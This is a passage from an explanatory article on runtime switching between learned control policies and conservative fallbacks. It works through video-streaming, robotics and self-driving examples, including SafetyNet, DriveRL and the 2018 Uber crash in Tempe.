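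The learned policy is Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists its inputs: the last bitrate, the length of the buffer, recent network speeds and download times, the options for the next chunk, and the number of chunks left. The conservative controller chooses a bitrate based mainly on the buffer, starting low when the buffer is nearly empty and going higher as it fills. This rule has no proof of safety, but it has worked well on many kinds of network and does not rely on a learned model of how the network behaves.

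A harmless task has two advantages for studying switching. Researchers can let either controller fail as often as they like, and can replay the same network conditions with the override off to see what a takeover cost. Both controllers also earn the same kind of reward, so nobody has to decide afterwards how many timeouts equal a collision. (The choice of μ has already settled how bad a freeze is.)

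### Three signals of unfamiliar conditions

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network data. Two were recordings, from a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, and four were synthetic, with speeds drawn at random from different probability distributions. They trained on each set and tested on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. They compared three signals for the switching rule.

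The first is the *novelty* of the inputs. At each step, the software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest network speeds. It passes the last five of these pairs (30 for the synthetic networks) to a one-class support vector machine, which has learned a boundary around most of the training data and classifies the new sample only as inside or outside it. After three "outside" results in a row, the buffer-based rule takes over.

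The second signal is *policy disagreement*. Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve five times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Each copy assigns a probability to every bitrate. The software discards the two copies furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the other three from their own average. The distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are identical.

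*Value disagreement* works similarly but uses five networks that estimate how much reward a single Pensieve policy will still collect. If the estimates differ widely, the training data probably included few situations like the present one.

For both kinds of disagreement, the buffer-based rule takes over when the signal's variance over the last five steps stays above a threshold for long enough. This filters out isolated noise, but a large, steady disagreement would not trigger a takeover because its variance is low.

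All three signals take at most about 4 ms to compute, which is fast enough for a decision made every few seconds. Their training times differ much more, from less than eight seconds for the novelty detector to about four hours for each value network and about eight hours for each extra policy.

A very sensitive rule would look safe under mismatch simply because it almost always used the conservative controller. To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues measured the novelty rule's reward under matched conditions, then adjusted the thresholds of the other two rules until they earned the same reward there. Any difference under mismatch therefore comes from the signal each rule uses. The comparison covers only one setting of each rule, though, and the ranking might change with stricter or looser thresholds.

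### What switching cost and what it prevented

On all six matched pairs, Pensieve running alone scored highest, followed by the switching systems and then the buffer-based rule. Because of needless takeovers, the switching systems kept only part of Pensieve's advantage over the buffer-based rule.

Under mismatch, Pensieve usually lost to the buffer-based rule, and sometimes to a player that picked bitrates at random. To compare different networks, Rotman and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and the buffer-based rule gets 1. All three switching systems had a better minimum, mean and median than Pensieve alone over the 30 mismatched pairs. Novelty had the best minimum and mean, while value disagreement had the best maximum. Policy disagreement had by far the lowest minimum of the three and a mean below that of random choice.

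Yet policy disagreement had a slightly higher median than the other two. Its good median and very poor mean suggest that the rule worked on most pairs but failed badly on a few, and a safety override is supposed to prevent such failures.

Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the five training runs produced five different but good policies. One might build up a long buffer before raising the bitrate, for instance, while another raises it early. Such policies disagree even under familiar network conditions. The threshold for disagreement therefore had to be set high to match the novelty rule's reward under those conditions, and the policy-disagreement rule then missed cases where disagreement was a real warning. The value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same policy.

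Of the other two signals, the novelty rule is safer because it switches to the conservative controller when the network is unfamiliar, even if Pensieve could handle it. Value disagreement can leave Pensieve in control on such a network if the value estimates agree, which probably explains its higher maximum.

A player that always used the buffer-based rule would score 1 on every mismatched pair. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if it gains more on familiar networks than it loses on unfamiliar ones before the buffer-based rule takes over, which depends on how often conditions change. The minimum over the 30 pairs is also not a strict worst case, since an untested pair could score lower.

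### Unfamiliar conditions are not always unsafe

Data from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) show how often a switching rule based only on novelty would be wrong. The simulated robots in the study had learned from demonstrations to sort blocks, stack blocks and push a T-shaped object into place. In some test runs, the objects had different sizes or the targets had moved. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the robots' success rates, for a hypothetical detector that flags every changed run and no familiar ones.

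| Task | Success in familiar runs | Success in changed runs | Failures missed | Successes interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89% | 57% | 8% | 66% |
| Stacking | 60% | 36% | 17% | 64% |
| Pushing the T | 40% | 29% | 46% | 42% |

These error rates depend on the mix of runs (three quarters were changed in the first two tasks, and half in the third). But better novelty detection could not reduce them, because the detector already recognises novelty perfectly.

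Römer and colleagues' system therefore combines novelty with uncertainty about the next action, and raises an alarm only when both are high. They argue that the spread of the proposed actions is a poor measure of uncertainty. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may propose both paths, which are far apart although either would work. Their system instead divides the possible positions into cells and calculates the entropy of the proposals, which is low if they fall into a few cells and high if they scatter over many. Rotman and colleagues suspected a similar problem with policy disagreement, which may be high because there are several good actions.

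Averaged over five tasks, two of them on real robots, the combined system caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Its novelty detector alone caught 89% of failures and raised an alarm in 55% of successful runs. An older novelty detector, based on clustering, caught 99% of failures but raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

Römer and colleagues also prove a limit on the false-alarm rate in familiar conditions, though not for the sensitive threshold used for these results. With a threshold that the proof covers, the system interrupted only 16% of successes but missed 28% of failures. The proof sets no limit on missed failures because the calibration uses only successful runs.

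### Detectors for robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model may be given a new task every day, so treating everything new as dangerous would make it nearly useless. *SAFE* (2025) reports typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones.

SAFE is a small network that estimates the risk of failure from the robot model's internal activity. It learns from both successful and failed runs to detect signs of failure that different tasks have in common. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of the detectors that measured distance from earlier runs and 50% for guessing.

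A good ranking does not settle where to set the threshold. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found that thresholds set on familiar runs became unreliable with clutter, different lighting or reworded instructions. They added runs with such changes to the training and calibration data. On a real robot arm, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The first model's improved score of 0.54 is still below the 0.73 that a detector would have scored on the same runs by predicting failure every time.

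*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for failed runs by combining two signals. One measures novelty in the robot model's internal activity. The other compares successive plans, since a robot whose plans keep changing is often about to fail. On six real tasks, the better signal varied with the task and the robot model. The system raises an alarm when either signal is high, whereas Römer and colleagues require both. An "either" rule catches failures that show up in only one signal, but it also produces the false alarms of both. When Römer and colleagues tried it with their sensitive threshold, it caught every failure but also interrupted 95% of successful runs.

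*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both errors most explicitly. The designer sets a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch before they happen. The software looks for a threshold that meets both limits with 90% confidence, and reports if it finds none. It found none in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, even though the permitted false-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 50%.

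When the method found a threshold, both limits held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those experiments, depending on the target, and the detection limit held in 57–90%. Two earlier ways of setting the threshold met the false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of experiments. The method is a clear improvement, but its guarantee still often fails on new tasks, where the robot most needs it.

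Early warning of failures on real robots is also still poor. Podolinsky and colleagues scored their detector by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. It scored 47.6% on familiar real-world tasks and 25.8% on new ones. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often the robot fails. If a fraction π of runs fail, and the detector catches a share β of failures and raises an alarm in a share α of successes, then

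share of alarms that are genuine = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose the detector raises an alarm in 70% of runs that fail (β) and 20% of runs that succeed (α). If half of all runs fail, 78% of alarms are genuine. If the robot improves until only 5% of runs fail, only 16% of alarms from the same detector are genuine. Most takeovers are then unnecessary, so a better learned policy needs a more precise switching rule.

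### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

An accurate alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at many points in each run and restarted from those points with different responses. Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, 14 contained a point from which simply continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery (pause, sometimes release the object, then draw back), the number rose to 34. In some other tests, the same script made success less likely. Whether the robot can recover from a state depends on the backup, as with the recoverable set.

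They also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start again. In simplified form, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

f = (π / (1 − π)) × (s / k)

where π is again the failure rate, s is the average saving per failure from stopping early, and k is the cost of interrupting a good run, including the new attempt. Suppose 10% of runs fail, stopping early saves time worth a quarter of a reset, and a false alarm costs 1.25 resets. The affordable rate is then only 2.2%.

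Using the measured costs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a limit of 2.0–3.3% even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms had a lower cost than never intervening.

This calculation includes only time and resets. If each failure in the example also broke something worth ten resets, and stopping prevented the breakage, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would rise to about 48%, even after allowing for breakages in the new attempts. A detector could therefore be well worth using on a robot that handles glass even if it is useless on one that sorts plastic blocks.

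Another response is to switch to a better controller. In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a small robot model hands control to a larger one when a detector predicts failure. The small model failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs on its own. The larger model, in control for about 38% of steps, rescued only 10.1% of those failures, but this was more than double the 4.6% it rescued when it took over for the same share of steps without regard to risk. Because the small model rarely succeeded, the experiment is a weak test of how much harm needless takeovers do. Chen cites an experiment with language models in which interventions based on a very accurate predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, because they disrupted runs that were going well.

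A recent test on a real robot is more encouraging. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a packing task in which the detector caught 15 of 18 failures and raised no false alarms. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 and completed 35 of 40 trials. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, 40 trials without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate below about 7.5% per trial. That bound is too high to show that the detector would meet the 2–3% limit in the stop-and-reset calculation.

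### Finding a safe default

The video player can switch to the buffer-based rule at any moment, and the worst result is a blurry or frozen picture. A robot holding a pan of hot oil has no equally safe default, because stopping, letting go and starting again could each cause harm.

Some systems therefore try the mildest response first. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that pauses when its camera images look abnormal. If the pause does not help, the robot makes a small movement, and if that fails too, it returns to a state from which it is likely to succeed. This sequence raised the success rate when people interfered or the robot strayed from its path. Pausing works well if a person has walked through the scene, but it does little if an object is already slipping.

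Other robots can stop using just the part of the controller that has become unreliable. *PROOF* (2026) trains a legged robot to walk both with and without vision. A network estimates the terrain from a depth camera and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is high, the robot ignores the camera and walks by the feel of its joints and body. This resembles the streaming fallback, because the simpler controller doesn't use the unreliable information. The robot still has to cross the terrain ahead, though, and without vision it cannot avoid a hole it has not yet touched.

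If a system has no predefined fallback, it can try to create one. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to help plan a fallback while the robot is running. It treats a plan as safe if it avoids known failure states. This approach covers more situations than a fixed manoeuvre, but it makes the conservative controller depend on a learned model too. An unfamiliar situation may also involve a kind of failure that nobody has listed.

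## Self-driving cars with a learned planner and a rule-based fallback

A car usually has several tolerable defaults, unlike a robot holding hot oil, which has no safe one. The car can keep its lane, drop back from the vehicle ahead or brake to a stop, and engineers can write rules for these manoeuvres in advance. Stopping can also cause harm, as robotaxis have shown. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system with a learned planner and a rule-based fallback, which the team built at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and used to drive a real car through San Francisco.

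The learned policy in SafetyNet is a *planner*, the part of the software that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Vitelli and colleagues used *imitation learning*, training the planner to reproduce 300 hours of expert human driving. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the planner never received a reward or penalty for the results of its own driving. Such a planner can make mistakes when the car drifts into situations that differ from those in the recordings. To reduce this problem, they shifted the car's position in some training examples so that the planner would also learn to recover.

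### Three checks and the nearest acceptable path

A rule-based *fallback layer* checks each path from the planner for physical feasibility, compliance with traffic law and likelihood of a collision. The path must stay within limits on acceleration, curvature and *jerk* (how quickly acceleration changes). The engineers took these limits from vehicle tests and usually tightened them for comfort. The layer rejects a path that runs a red light or stop sign, violates another driver's right of way or leaves the drivable surface. A separate module predicts where other road users will be, and the layer rejects a path that overlaps with any of these predicted positions or leaves too small a gap in distance or time.

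If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the software generates alternative paths along the lane that hold a speed, hold a distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on them and chooses the acceptable one closest to the planner's original path.

Suppose the planner's path puts the car 10, 20 and 30 m ahead after one, two and three seconds, but a bus will block everything beyond 27 m. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would put the car at 9.5, 18 and 25.5 m. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² would put it at 7, 8.3 and 8.3 m. Both are acceptable, but the car brakes gently because that keeps it closer to the planner's path. The distance from that path is the square root of the summed squared differences, which is about 5 m for gentle braking and 25 m for the emergency stop.

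SafetyNet behaves partly like the adjusting filters described earlier, because it departs from the learned planner's choice as little as it can. But the closest acceptable path will often only just pass the checks, so any margin has to be built into their limits, such as the minimum gap to other vehicles.

### What the fallback prevented and what it cost

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision.

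| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of anything, so actual contact would be rarer. Passive driving means falling behind the recorded human driver while travelling more than 5 m/s slower.

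The fallback prevented 86.9 collisions per 1,000 miles and added 63.1 passive events, or about 0.7 for each collision avoided. On the robot dog, there were about 0.9 extra timeouts for each collision avoided. Even without counting the other improvements, the fallback would make overall results worse only if a passive event were more than about 1.4 times as bad as a collision.

The conservative controller reduced harsh braking even though it has an emergency stop. This is partly because the test used jerk to identify harsh braking, and the feasibility check rejects paths with too much jerk.

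Most of the passive driving came from the learned planner. On its own, it had 213.9 such events, more than three quarters of the combined system's total. Extra training data eventually stopped helping. Vitelli and colleagues blame *causal confusion*, in which a network learns to rely on something that accompanies the right action rather than on what causes it. For example, a stationary car in a recording is usually still stationary a moment later, so a network may learn to keep the car stopped because it is already stopped.

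They then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers aboard. The fallback controlled the car about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated collision rates, that distance would produce about 14 collisions without the fallback and 0.7 with it. Even a drive without collisions would therefore be weak evidence that the real collision rate was as low as the simulated one.

### A missed failure and a missing comparison

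In one simulated failure, the learned planner brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. The path passed the safety checks because none of them limited how close the car could come to a lane boundary. An oncoming vehicle then changed speed suddenly, and the fallback path could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. Vitelli and colleagues also acknowledge that the fallback layer does not fully account for uncertainty in its predictions of what other road users will do.

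The underlying problem is that the checks test whether a path is acceptable if the predictions are right, but not whether the car could still find an acceptable path if they are wrong. A recoverable set is meant to cover that second case. Black-Box Simplex handles part of this by keeping a previously checked backup plan, though on a road its proof would also depend on assumptions about other drivers.

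The results also lack a run in which a rule-based planner drove alone, so they give no value for r_C in the formula for average return. They show what the fallback adds to the learned planner, but not whether the combination outperforms the fallback alone. Vitelli and colleagues argue that rule-based planners need costly new rules for each kind of situation and each new city. That may well be true, but in this test a car that always followed the fallback's lane-keeping paths might have had fewer collisions, and nobody knows how much slower it would have been.

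### The evaluator in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

By 2026 a similar pairing was close to reaching ordinary buyers. NVIDIA supplies the new Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end software stack for "core driving" and a "parallel classical safety stack". An *end-to-end* system is a trained model that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands without separate hand-designed stages. The model family is called Alpamayo, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was trained "from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026).

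According to a January 2026 TechInformed report, Huang also said that when the system is not very confident about a situation, a "policy and safety evaluator" hands control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the evaluator as a separate part of the software, alongside the classical driving tools and a safety operating system called Halos.

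In these accounts, the companies do not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, where its threshold lies or when the learned stack gets control back. They also give no figures for how often the classical stack drives, takes over needlessly or fails to take over when it should. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how much the switching reduces average performance or how much danger it removes.

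The missing details matter because Huang's description fits two different designs. The evaluator may rely on the learned model's own confidence, like the disagreement signals tested on video streaming, in which case it would miss mistakes the model is confident about. Or the classical stack may also check every path against its own perception of the road, as SafetyNet does, and could then reject a path however confident the learned model is. NVIDIA mentions "fail-safe checks", which suggests that the system does at least some independent checking.

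The driver is a further safeguard, because Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. In January, NVIDIA expected a US launch in the first quarter of 2026, but DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports early access for selected Californian customers in December 2026 and a release in the rest of the country in spring 2027. According to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*, the system has Level 2 approval in Germany and will go on sale in the first half of 2027. Drivers in China already have the function, but Leichsenring, in *Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, describes the version developed with NVIDIA as the one for Europe and the United States.

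There is little independent evidence so far about how well the car drives. In *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, Hogan was impressed by its driving on a 25-minute loop through San Francisco in November 2026, on a trip that Mercedes paid for. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, even a flawless drive of that length would support only the claim that the car fails less than about seven times per hour. The car requires a hand on the wheel in cities, but it often went about five minutes without reminding Hogan. Drivers' attention will matter because they have to catch whatever the evaluator misses.

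### The case for one end-to-end model

Hogan contrasts the Mercedes system with Tesla's, which uses a single end-to-end neural network. NVIDIA relies on such a model for most of the driving. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* argues that a unified model "helps avoid overcomplicated pipelines" and offers "a more holistic, data-driven approach" than the older design, which has separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path.

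The argument for driving with a model that works directly from camera images is that each component in a pipeline passes on only what its designers decided to include. A detector may report a pedestrian's position and speed but not that the person is looking at a phone. The planner then cannot use that information, whereas a model that works from the images can learn to use anything visible in them. Engineers can also improve the model by adding data, without writing a new rule for each situation.

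Rare events are the hardest test for either approach. Huang argues that a model able to reason will handle them because unusual scenes can be "decomposed into quite normal circumstances". A list of rules covers only the situations its writers anticipated, so a rule-based fallback can override a good decision. For example, SafetyNet's check on leaving the drivable surface would stop a learned planner from putting two wheels on the kerb to let an ambulance through.

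SafetyNet's results only partly support the argument about data. When Vitelli and colleagues increased the training data from 5 to 300 hours, the planner's average error in predicting the human driver's position over four seconds fell from 2.52 to 1.18 m. Doubling the data from 150 to 300 hours accounted for only 4 cm of that drop. Collisions also fell slowly. The results show that a planner can get steadily better at copying people and still crash often. But 300 hours is a tiny amount by current standards, so they don't show where larger models would level off.

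NVIDIA does not consider the end-to-end model sufficient by itself, and the same safety report recommends adding good uncertainty estimates and guardrails. In a Level 2 car without a rule-based stack, the driver is the conservative controller, and the driver's attention serves as the switching rule. Hogan notes that Tesla relies on a driver-monitoring camera that is fairly easy to fool. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether written rules or an attentive person will catch more of the model's mistakes. A driverless car cannot rely on a person to intervene within the second or two that many emergencies allow.

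### A safe stop that hid a dangerous planner

Motional, which develops robotaxis, has also run a learned planner with rule-based safety systems as a backup. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested an experimental version of the planner in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a study by Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that *Nature* published in September 2026. The planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving to score candidate paths by how human-like they were. At each step it chose the highest-scoring of 146 candidates.

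An added layer translated the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final choice of path had to depend on those concepts. A screen showed the safety driver how strongly each concept was active.

In one set of tests on a closed site, the safety driver switched on self-driving mode while approaching a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, although the displayed probability of "close to cyclist" never exceeded 1%. A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit one. The car's built-in rules had overridden the planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the intervention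 as emergency braking that started when the car got too close.

The screen gave a useful reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence that the planner was dangerous. On test data, only 23% of the screen's positive readings were correct on average, and it was almost useless for recognising cyclists. A low reading could therefore have come from a fault in the added layer. The analysis of the chosen paths established that the planner was dangerous.

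Little in the planner's average performance had suggested a problem either. In simulation, it was competitive with the best entries in a public planning challenge, although it did worse from a standstill, with 19% of those runs ending in a collision. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an account of the study, that the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", so the result does not describe Motional's current robotaxis.

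A simple product shows how a fallback can hide such a fault:

collisions observed = failures of the learned planner × share the fallback misses

In SafetyNet's simulation, the planner alone had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, and the fallback failed to prevent about 5% of them. Suppose a software update doubled the planner's failures and the fallback still missed 5%. Over 150 miles, the expected number of collisions would rise from 0.7 to 1.4, which is too small a change to detect in a single test. The number of collisions that the fallback prevented would rise from 13 to 26, which is much easier to notice if somebody counts them.

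Vitelli and colleagues found that their fallback kept collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. They present this as an advantage, since engineers can put immature planners on the road sooner. But it also means the car's collision record mainly measures the fallback. A company that mistakes the record for a measure of the planner may start using the planner on faster roads, where the fallback has less margin to avoid a collision.

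Speed was a hazard in the cyclist tests too, because the safety driver chose the speed at which to switch on self-driving. With the dry-road figures from the earlier braking example, a car needs 10.3 m to stop from 10 m/s and 21.8 m from 15 m/s, so a driver who trusts the planner enough to go 50% faster more than doubles the emergency stopping distance. After noticing the low readings, the safety driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

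Kenny and colleagues showed 120 participants videos of this test and of two other puzzling stops. Those who saw only a generic explanation tended to accept the driver's first, mistaken account of what the car was doing. Their average agreement was 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.4 among those who saw the concept readings.

Advocates of end-to-end models worry about gaps like the missing cyclist inputs. An end-to-end planner would have received the images of the cyclist. It might still have ignored them if its training data contained few cyclists, and engineers would then have had no list of inputs to check for the omission.

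Engineers can find such faults by counting each justified takeover as a failure of the learned planner, even if the car stopped safely, and replaying the situation in simulation with the fallback switched off. The replay has to be *closed-loop*, meaning that the simulated car carries out each decision and then deals with the consequences. Comparing planned paths with recordings is not enough. NVIDIA explains in a guide to its Alpamayo 2 Super model that such a comparison misses everything that happens after the first action, including how other drivers respond. Its closed-loop tests on 913 scenes revealed collisions and near misses that the comparison with recordings had not shown.

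### What stronger reinforcement learning does to the cost of a takeover

SafetyNet's planner was weak enough that switching to simple rules improved most of the results its designers measured. Planners trained by reinforcement learning are now much stronger. *DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, DriveRL, built at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi. DriveRL is a small network with 5.7 million parameters. It learned without copying human driving, using recordings only for starting scenes and destinations.

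DriveRL trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which ran up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once. At full capacity, that is roughly 330 years of driving. Perfect driving earns at most 1 point over a 22-second run, and reaching the destination earns another 0.5. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, while leaving the road subtracts about 2. The penalty for a crash is therefore fixed, and enough reward on other runs can outweigh it.

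The table gives scores from nuPlan, a public benchmark that rates progress, safety, legality and comfort from 0 to 100. In these tests, most other vehicles react to the planner's car. IDM is a simple rule for following the vehicle ahead, and PDM-Closed is a stronger rule-based planner. Diffusion Planner learned from human driving.

| Planner | Standard scenarios | Hard scenarios | Random scenarios |
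|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 91.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 69.2 | 82.9 |
| DriveRL | 94.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 |

These figures offer the kind of comparison that SafetyNet lacked. PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner on all three sets, so a takeover by PDM-Closed would, on average, have raised the score. But PDM-Closed scored lower than DriveRL, by 2.1 points on standard scenarios and 14.0 on hard ones. If the fallback drove for 7.9% of the time, as in San Francisco, Diffusion Planner's score would rise by about 0.7 points on standard scenarios, while DriveRL's would fall by about 0.2 on standard scenarios and 1.1 on hard ones. These estimates are rough because they use averages over whole scenarios, whereas takeovers happen at particular moments.

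A better planner also leaves the fallback fewer collisions to prevent. Suppose a new planner had a hundredth as many collisions as SafetyNet's planner, and the fallback still prevented 95% of them and still added 63.1 passive events per 1,000 miles. The ratio would rise from 0.7 to about 73 added passive events per collision avoided. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because the fallback would also reject fewer of the better planner's paths. But the passive events caused by needless takeovers would remain until engineers improved the checks.

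DriveRL is still far from safe enough to drive without a fallback. Its collision score on the standard scenarios was 98.57 out of 100. If each collision scores zero, that means about 16 collisions in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, or one every 17 minutes. The scenarios were chosen for being eventful, so the rate in ordinary driving should be lower.

GigaFlow, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, learned by *self-play*, driving among copies of itself. In its own simulator it drove more than three million kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), but on the standard nuPlan scenarios it scored 93.8, slightly below DriveRL. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GigaFlow trained entirely on synthetic maps with vehicles that all handled the same way. The two results measure different things, and GigaFlow's record among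 well-behaved copies of itself is weak evidence of how it would perform in human traffic.

The Xiaomi team's reward also did not penalise DriveRL for running red lights, although the planner receives the state of the traffic lights. A rule-based check for red lights could cover this case with very little loss of performance, since it would intervene only when the planner was about to run one.

DriveRL has its own optional switching rule. The software simulates the network's first choice and up to 63 alternative actions sampled from the same network for five steps each, then estimates the reward that would follow. It replaces the first choice only if an alternative scores at least 0.03 higher, because a smaller difference could be an error in the estimate. With 63 alternatives, this raised the mean nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57, though it made no difference on the hard scenarios with reacting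 traffic. This kind of switching improves average performance, but the alternatives and estimates come from the same training as the first choice, so the search will probably share any blind spots that training left.

Most of these tests resemble DriveRL's training, because the other cars follow versions of the IDM rule both in half of its training scenes and in the nuPlan tests above. On a different benchmark, which starts the car from disturbed positions in part of the test, DriveRL scored 55.6 and PDM-Closed 56.6, although DriveRL did better on collisions. In such conditions, a takeover would make almost no difference to the average score. The Xiaomi team has also put a version of DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars and shown it driving on a crowded city road, but *DriveZero* gives no mileage or intervention count for that trial.

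DriveRL also receives a prepared description of the scene, including the position of every nearby road user, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. The team therefore trained a second planner, also called DriveZero, to reproduce DriveRL's paths from camera images alone. With extra simulated training data, it scored 95.3 on a benchmark where the human driver scored 94.8. In an unfamiliar simulator, without further training, the same planner completed an average of only 54.5% of each route. Switching to a conservative controller on the stretches where it failed would have sacrificed little performance.

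## Three robotaxi incidents involving braking, pulling over and stopping

A takeover helps only if the conservative controller can then keep the car safe. Three robotaxi incidents show that this can't be taken for granted on the road, even though braking and stopping seem harmless. An Uber test car in Arizona held back its emergency braking. A Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Waymo cars in the same city waited at dark traffic lights for remote workers who had more requests than they could answer.

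In each case the car's normal driving software corresponds to the learned policy, whether or not all of it was learned. All three incidents are failures of the cautious response, but they do not show that the driving software would have done better without it.

### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

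| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | about 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
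| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm sounds, plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber called the one-second pause *action suppression*. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would take deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator received no warning when the pause began.

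After the pause, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within those two limits. But an emergency was by definition a situation the car could not handle within those limits, so it would brake hard only if the danger had eased during the pause. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. It needed about 40 m to stop within Uber's limits, but only about 21 m at 0.92 g, the average deceleration that the police thought possible on that road. The limits therefore nearly doubled the distance at which a takeover had to begin. If the car had braked without the pause but kept to both limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. At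 0.92 g, with the 0.2 s brake delay used in the earlier braking example, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

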